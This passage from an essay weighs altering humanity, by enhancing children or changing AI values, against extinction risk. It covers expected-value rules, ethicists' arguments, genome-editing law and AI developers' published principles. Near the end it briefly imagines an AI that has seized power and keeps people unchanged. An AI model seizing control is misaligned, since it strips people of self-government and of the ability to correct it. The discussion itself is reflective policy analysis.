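If the yearly chance is 10%, the figure falls to 2.5%.

Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should be confident AGI will arrive so soon, because today's models get most of their abilities from human examples and are still poor at forming new concepts. Those limits are risky to rely on when AI is advancing so fast. A reader of the *FAQ* answered that the leading models can already produce strong technical results, and that training by trial and error can create skills nobody demonstrated to them.

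His other reply doesn't require AGI to be far off. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe in 40 years with extra effort, or in 50 without it. The effort then prevents extinction in every case where AGI would have arrived between those dates. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the effort lowers the risk of extinction by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance is 10%, the reduction is about 1 point, which is still a lot for one project. But this holds only if the children would succeed once they had grown up.

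Enhancing adults would avoid the wait. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join an effort to do this if one existed on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he doubts that a smaller one would be any faster. No one knows how to make an adult much smarter, and each trial might take a year and yield data on one person. The same commenter also suggests building safe AI first and using it to help with enhancement later. That would avoid the wait too, but only if unenhanced people can make AI safe, which backers of the enhancement plan doubt.

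### A rule for the trade

Both proposals offer a lower chance of extinction in exchange for altered survivors. Let q₀ be the chance of extinction without the change and q₁ the chance with it. Count extinction as 0 and unaltered survival as 1, and let altered survival be worth *v*. The expected value is 1 − q₀ without the change and (1 − q₁) × *v* with it, so the change pays if

*v* > (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁).

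A change that would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10% is worth accepting only if *v* exceeds 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. People should then accept the change if it removes a twentieth of what makes survival valuable, but not if it removes a fifth.

The harm from the change might also be uncertain. Suppose the change would probably do no harm but has a chance *c* of destroying everything of value, for example by producing successors who feel nothing. The average value of altered survival is then 1 − *c*, so the change is worth accepting only if *c* is below about 11%.

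| Extinction risk without the change | With the change | *v* must exceed | *c* must stay below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 19% | 0.99 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.89 | 11% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.83 | 17% |
| 90% | 80% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 1.07 | no value is low enough |

The same ten-point cut in risk justifies a much larger sacrifice when extinction is more likely. This may be one reason why people who think AI will almost certainly kill everyone are willing to consider redesigning children. In Benson-Tilsen's example with a 5% yearly chance of extinction, survival rises from 7.7% to 12.9%, and the change is worthwhile if *v* is above 0.60. But if the enhanced generation had a one-in-ten chance of making the world safe ten years sooner, *v* would have to be above 0.94.

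The last row covers the case where Benson-Tilsen's worries are right and cleverer people make AI more dangerous. To be worth accepting, the change would then have to be an improvement in itself. Persson and Savulescu presumably think their proposed change would be. If they are right, *v* is above 1 and safety requires no sacrifice.

### Would enhanced children share ordinary human values?

For very clever children, *v* depends partly on what they would care about. In a long online debate about genetically engineered "superbabies", one defender of the idea said that such children would still have fear, love, empathy, guilt and language, and would be open to working out shared values with the rest of us. He guessed that 99% of people are kind or at least harmless. He thought most of the children would turn out fine if parents selected lightly for kindness and treated them well.

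An advocate of very large increases in intelligence has also argued that the genetic change would be smaller than it sounds. Suppose 10,000 variants affect intelligence, and people on average have the helpful version of half of them. The standard deviation is then √(10,000 × ½ × ½), or 50 variants, so a child seven standard deviations above average would have 5,350 helpful versions. He argues that some people naturally have 5,300 and are perfectly sane, so he thinks it would be strange if another 50 caused major psychological problems. But on this model only about eight people now alive would have as many as 5,300, too few to show that adding another 50 is safe.

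The critics replied that ordinary human values are not very reassuring. People with all the usual emotions carried out the genocides of the twentieth century, and humans have driven many other species to extinction. One critic suggested that most people seem nice because they have never had much unaccountable power, which great intelligence might give them. Parents would also be able to choose intelligence long before they could choose kindness. One participant compared this to the AI industry, where companies work on capabilities first and hope to get to alignment later.

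The two sides were partly answering different questions. Whether the children would still have human emotions affects *v*, while the critics' examples, mostly of people just like us doing terrible things, affect q₁. A brilliant tyrant with ordinary human motives would be a disaster but not a constitutive change. The defenders have the better case about emotions, at least for the first generation and compared with AI, because nobody would be trying to remove the children's emotions. But they haven't shown that keeping those emotions would make very clever people safe.

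A commenter on *New cause area* proposed that a charity offer free cognitive enhancement to people who also accept moral enhancement. The commenter admitted that somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement. The plan also can't work at present, because no one can provide moral enhancement.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule needs a single figure for *v*, but people disagree too much to supply one. For a world of conscious uploads, Finneron-Burns would put it at 0, while Shiller might put it well above 1. It could also be negative. In the discussion of superbabies, one participant preferred being turned into paperclips to living under a genetically enhanced "god-emperor" who could torture people for fun. For anyone who agrees, such a world is worse than extinction, so even a small chance of it could outweigh a large gain in safety.

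The rule also treats the choice as now or never. Suppose again that the change would cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and that *v* is equally likely to be 1 or 0.8. The average is 0.9, so changing now is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, slightly more than the 0.80 from not changing. But if people could first find out which figure was right, they would go ahead only if *v* were 1. Waiting would then be worth 0.85, the average of 0.90 and 0.80, minus any extra risk from the delay. It would be better than changing now unless it added more than four percentage points to the chance of extinction. Somebody who expects dangerous AI within five years will think waiting would add far more.

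Waiting has this value because the change is hard to undo. Even if people could reverse it after the danger passed, those it had changed might not want to.

The children who would live with the change also haven't consented to it, while people alive today would get some of the protection. Benson-Tilsen doesn't want anyone to pressure parents into having clever children for humanity's sake, so he calls for a "motivational firewall" between his own reasons for developing the technology and the parents' reasons for using it. This might protect parents, but it would do less for a girl who wanted to be a gardener and grew up knowing that strangers had hoped she would save the world. Gregg's trustees would have to put her interests first, even when something else would be more useful to everyone.

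Jonas held that nobody may gamble with either the existence or the essence of humanity, so he would have refused to weigh one against the other. People can follow this rule only when they can decline both gambles. If Persson and Savulescu are right, declining to change people is itself a gamble with humanity's existence. Jonas's rule would then forbid both changing people and leaving them as they are, unless "essence" is read narrowly enough to permit a change that made people more just.

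### Is it safer to decline?

Nicholas Agar rejects radical enhancement and thinks that declining it is safer. He separates the external goods that an ability produces from the internal goods of using it. For a chess player, prize money is an external good, and the pleasure of suddenly seeing a brilliant move is an internal one. A calculator gets the right answer without giving anyone the experience of working it out. Agar fears that people with abilities far beyond the human range would lose most of the internal goods that now make life worth living. People don't need to take that risk to get the external goods, because machines can supply them. A pharaoh who wanted a pyramid would do better to invest in machines for hauling the stone than to try to give his workers stronger limbs.

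The philosopher John Danaher recasts this as an argument from moral uncertainty. Suppose you think eating meat is probably fine but might be a grave wrong. You should order the chickpea curry rather than the steak, because you give up at most a little pleasure and avoid the risk of doing something terrible. Similarly, we don't know whether enhanced people would find new internal goods to replace the old ones. If they didn't, enhancement would be a terrible loss. If they did, we would still have given up goods we understand for goods we don't, and machines could have supplied the other benefits. Declining enhancement seems acceptable either way.

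Danaher thinks the argument fails because declining enhancement also carries moral risks. Agar's machines can erode the internal goods. When a machine takes over from a surgeon or a teacher, patients and pupils may do just as well, but the surgeon and the teacher lose the satisfaction of doing something difficult that matters. Enhancement might let people keep up with the machines and keep the work they value. The catastrophes Persson and Savulescu describe add to the risks of declining. Because both choices carry serious risks, uncertainty alone doesn't favour either.

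This answers the claim that declining enhancement is safe, but it doesn't show that enhancement would work. AI may improve so quickly that even people with 50 extra IQ points couldn't keep up.

Danaher also sees a gap in Persson and Savulescu's case. They assume that humans will keep making the important decisions and so must become better at making them. But if the aim is only to prevent catastrophe, people could instead hand those decisions to machines that would make them more wisely. Anyone who prefers improving people needs a reason to want people to keep deciding for themselves, and Agar's internal goods may be the best one.

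## What do present laws and rules protect?

Laws already limit some decisions that could change what humanity is, whether people or machines make them. Most present rules on genetics and AI protect people's lives or individual rights rather than the character of humanity. A few texts on genetics mention the human species, but they protect its genome, and none names a trait, such as responsibility or grief, that later generations should keep. The latest official statements on AI call for humans to stay in control, which would leave people free to change themselves.

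### The genome as heritage

Article 1 of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) makes the genome the basis of the unity of "all members of the human family" and adds that "in a symbolic sense, it is the heritage of humanity." Article 3 accepts that the genome "by its nature evolves", so "heritage" can't mean here that the genome must never change, even though the word suggests something to hand on intact.

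Most of the other articles protect individuals. They require consent, forbid genetic discrimination, and entitle people to compensation if an intervention on their genome harms them. The girl whose parents had her embryo edited might be able to claim compensation if the edit injured her, but a girl whose parents chose her from five embryos could not, because nobody altered her genome.

The declaration is firmer about cloning than about editing. Article 11 rules out reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity. Article 24 only makes UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee responsible for identifying practices that "could be contrary to human dignity, such as germ-line interventions", meaning changes that descendants inherit. *Heritable human genome editing* reports that the committee saw no reason to alter this implied prohibition in 2003 and called for a moratorium in 2015. States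 adopted the declaration unanimously, but UNESCO describes their undertaking as a "moral commitment", so a government that broke it would face criticism rather than legal action.

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, is a treaty that came into force in December 1999 and binds the states that ratify it. Article 13 allows modification of the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if "its aim is not to introduce any modification in the genome ...". A cancer drug that unintentionally alters a patient's sperm therefore doesn't break the rule. The article bars deliberate heritable edits whatever their purpose, whether to save a child from a fatal disease or to make her obedient.

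The Oviedo Convention comes closer than any other binding rule to naming constitutive risk. Its drafters warned in their explanatory notes, quoted in Charo's *Germline Engineering and Human Rights*, that misuse of genetics could endanger "not only the individual but the species itself". Their ultimate fear was that somebody would deliberately produce people, or whole groups, with "particular characteristics and required qualities".

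A Council of Europe committee re-examined Article 13 and left it unchanged. *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) clarifies that scientists may edit embryos, eggs and sperm in approved research, but that nobody may use the edited ones to have a child.

### A treaty to preserve the species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species to extend such a ban to the whole world. Member states would have to prohibit starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo, egg or sperm with a deliberate inheritable change. They could not exempt themselves from any part of the convention. An international body would monitor clinics and laboratories and publicly denounce violators, and starting such a pregnancy would become an international crime.

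The three lawyers argue mainly from human rights, which they think depend on all of us belonging to one species. If engineers created a new species, its members might regard ordinary humans as savages fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary humans might foresee this and strike first. Because of this potential for genocide, they call species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

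They also argue that no scientist or company has the authority to redesign humanity, so the choice should belong to a body that represents everyone on the planet. A ban would put the burden of proof on people who want the change, since they would first have to get the law repealed. But the three don't treat the ban as absolute. They accept that cloning could save humanity if a catastrophe left everyone sterile, though they see no such need now or in the foreseeable future.

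The argument from genocide is about protecting lives, and it is the weaker of the two. People have committed genocide against members of their own species many times, and Kornienko's doubts about whether editing could produce a new species also count against the argument. The argument from authority concerns what humanity is, but the treaty's text fits it badly. The treaty would ban replacing a disease variant with the version most people already carry, but would permit a drug that made a whole population docile.

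Critics say that rules like these treat the genome as humanity's essence. Gregg (2022), in *Should We Modify Future Persons — and Our Entire Species — Genetically?*, objects that they freeze the genome at its present stage of evolution, although it has changed before and will change again. Charo adds that many people carry Neanderthal DNA, so there is no purely human genome to defend. Giving a child a healthy variant that other people already have does not change the range of human traits. She also doubts that human rights depend on having a human genome, and quotes Peter Mills of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, who would extend rights to any being we could welcome into our moral community, including an AI.

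These critics are right that we shouldn't protect the genome for its own sake, but they haven't shown that nothing else about humanity needs protecting. Mills's principle covers how to treat posthumans once they exist, but not whether to make them.

No treaty of this kind exists, and governments failed to agree even on a narrower one. France and Germany proposed a worldwide ban on human cloning, but in November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Nearly all governments opposed cloning to produce babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

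### What countries allow now

No country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. The other 31 neither clearly prohibited it nor permitted it.

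The table gives some examples. The British and American entries draw on ISCT's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025), the German one on the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*, and the Chinese and Canadian ones on BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* and *Embryo gene-editing in Canada*.

| Where | Position on heritable editing |
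| --- | --- |
| States that have ratified the Oviedo Convention | The treaty forbids it |
| Britain and Germany | Neither has joined the convention, but national law forbids it |
| Canada | The law forbids any edit that descendants could inherit, even in a laboratory embryo |
| China | Implanting an edited embryo is a crime |
| United States | No federal law bans the research, but the drug regulator may not consider clinical trials |
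| South Africa | Lawyers disagree about what the law forbids |

The American restriction is a rider, a clause that Congress attaches to a yearly spending law, so it would lapse if Congress left it out. Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances* reports that Peter Marks, then a senior official at the regulator, thought the United States might have to reconsider if other countries allowed the practice. Companies are already pressing for such a change. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that Origin Genomics, a New York startup, hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

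South Africa's position has changed most recently. Its research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew that section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns. The country's health law bans reproductive cloning, but lawyers dispute whether the ban covers editing. At a national meeting in October 2026, the legal scholar Donrich Thaldar cited a recent court ruling on choosing a baby's sex through IVF. He argued that editing should also fall under parents' constitutional right to make reproductive choices, so the state would have to justify any limit. The meeting reached no decision.

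Scientific societies have asked for a pause instead of a permanent ban. In 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing because it was too risky to use in patients (Flinn, 2025, *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing*). One of them, ISCT, later wrote that heritable editing had no good use yet and little money in it, and that banning everything now would leave room for flexibility later. In October 2026 the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026).

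A moratorium based on safety protects the first children born using a new method. Once the method became safe, the reason for the moratorium would be gone, whatever parents or governments wanted to use the method for.

### Barriers and speed bumps

John Evans, who studies the history of this debate at the University of California, San Diego, describes it as a slippery slope in *The slippery slope of the human gene editing debate* (2020), an essay for Oxford University Press. The slope runs from treating a sick person's own cells, which everybody approves of, down to a society that designs people for particular purposes, as in *Brave New World*. Each step down gets people used to the practice and makes the next step more likely. People could safely step onto the slope because they trusted a barrier partway down, the rule against changes that descendants inherit, which held for about fifty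 years.

Evans thinks it no longer holds. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* records that, after He Jiankui's announcement in 2018, the organisers of an international summit judged clinical trials too risky but also wanted to define "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. *Are we ready?* (Ricks, 2021) quotes Evans's interpretation that the summit's leaders implicitly agreed with He that heritable genome editing is acceptable in principle if it is safe.

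He argues that the remaining limits are only speed bumps, which set conditions for going further but no point at which to stop. If safety were the only condition, designing children to be obedient would be allowed as long as it was safe. If the only condition were that parents choose freely, they could choose anything. Limiting edits to "health" might exclude little, because the World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and almost any trait might contribute to that.

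The old barrier covered only alterations to DNA, so it does not prevent embryo selection. Parents can already attempt enhancement by choosing embryos using the intelligence scores that some companies sell. The speed bumps also do little to slow selection, because it introduces no new mutations, parents choose it, and sellers can describe much of it as health care. Society has therefore reached a practice near the bottom of Evans's slope, although selection's effects are still small.

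This also weakens one of Charo's replies to the pessimists. She pointed out in 2018 that people had feared the misuse of prenatal tests, IVF and embryo testing, but that parents still used embryo testing almost entirely for serious conditions, which is less true now.

Lawmakers can restrict selection. Article 14 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention forbids using assisted reproduction to choose a child's sex, except to avoid a serious sex-related hereditary disease. But neither Article 13 nor Article 14 prevents a couple from choosing the embryo with the calmest predicted temperament.

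*Setting ethical limits on human gene editing* (Evans, 2021) finds that most of the possible barriers further down the slippery slope are too weak. Evans has defended one of them, the median, which would let parents raise a child to the middle of the population on any trait but no higher. This would help the disadvantaged without giving anyone an advantage.

The trouble is that the median can move. Take an IQ-like trait with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and suppose that everyone below 100 is raised to exactly 100. The average then rises by

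15/√(2π) ≈ 6 points.

If the trait were entirely genetic, the next generation would average about 106 before any editing, and its median would also be higher. Parents could then edit up to the new median, and each later generation could do the same. The population would move a long way even though every generation obeyed the rule. Fixing the limit at the first generation's median would prevent this.

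### What AI developers promise

No binding rule on AI has an equivalent of Article 13. The closest is probably in the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban protects individuals. If a chatbot used only honest arguments to convince a man that grief was a waste of time, he would have no grounds for complaint under the Act.

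Some developers publish their own rules for what their models should value. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight and to respect people's ability to think for themselves. The company reasons that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to pursue their own agenda with users, and commit the company not to let anyone use its models for mass manipulation.

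Both companies therefore restrict how a model may influence people, but neither limits the overall effect of that influence. A chatbot that honestly gives the same advice to a hundred million people manipulates nobody, even if they gradually come to share its outlook. Anthropic does want Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, but doesn't specify how much sameness would be too much or who would measure it.

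Anthropic also says that when Claude helps build other models, it should shape them as the people responsible intend and should not try to preserve its own traits in them. That rule addresses a model that deliberately passes on its values, but it offers little protection against accidents like the owl preference that passed through lists of numbers.

The companies haven't limited how far they may change the values of their next models. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution and admits that parts of it may look badly wrong in retrospect. Allowing revisions is sensible, because a document that nobody could revise would be a form of value lock-in. But if the document changes every year, testing new models only against the latest version would miss slow drift across versions.

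### Control is not constancy

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham warned that AI might be close to a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

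Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI that month, in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. None of these statements is binding yet.

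Present laws and rules address real dangers, including extinction. But even if the Manchester Compact succeeded completely, and no AI system ever acted against the wishes of the people responsible for it, a government could still tell its AI to design lessons, drugs and embryo scores that made the next generation more obedient. Or a free people could vote in successive referendums to use AI to rid themselves of jealousy and then of grief. Both changes would be constitutive, even though humans had been in control throughout.

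Conversely, an AI that had seized power might keep people just as they are, including their humor and funeral customs, much as a nature reserve keeps wolves. Most people would call that a catastrophe, but it would be a constitutive change only if governing ourselves is part of what makes us human, and Jonas would probably have said it is.

Human control is still worth having, because people who have lost it can't correct a mistake, but it is only as good as the judgement of those who exercise it. Officials who must approve every important decision an AI proposes might have learned at school, from earlier versions of the same AI, what a good decision looks like. They might then approve things their grandparents would have stopped, without breaking the rule that humans stay in control. That rule also depends on who counts as human. If uploads count, they could replace every biological person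 without breaking it.

### Deciding, noticing and undoing

In most countries, a couple who wanted to edit their embryo would first have to get the law changed. People disagree about who should have the final say. Annas and his co-authors would give it to a body representing the world, Thaldar would give parents a constitutional claim, and Gregg would have the present generation act as trustees. By contrast, an AI company seldom needs anyone's permission to change the values of its next model, and the model's users and their children have no vote in the decision.

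A forbidden edit might be hard to detect. The world knows about Lulu and Nana because He Jiankui announced their births. A laboratory could compare a child's DNA with her parents', but every child has several dozen new mutations, so a single-letter edit could be mistaken for one of them. Ten well-known protective variants that neither parent carried would be much harder to explain, but embryo selection leaves no such evidence because it introduces no new variants.

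Changes in an AI model are easier to look for than changes in people, because developers can ask every version the same questions, although these tests miss signs of some traits. If a survey repeated for fifty years showed that people had become less willing to disagree with one another, researchers would still struggle to separate the effect of chatbots from that of schools, wealth or politics.

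A mistake is also easier to reverse in a model than in a person, because a company can keep an old model and go back to it. Gregg points out that an edited person can only respond to what others have already done to her. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that new molecular ways of reversing edits undermine the traditional case for a ban, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026). Reversibility would answer part of the objection, especially if descendants could have the edit removed before it affected their children. But reversing the edit in an adult would not give her the childhood she would have had without it.

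A court could order a company to withdraw a model, but its former users would still have whatever values they had learned from it. They could reason their way out of those values, but nobody could restore their society to an earlier state.
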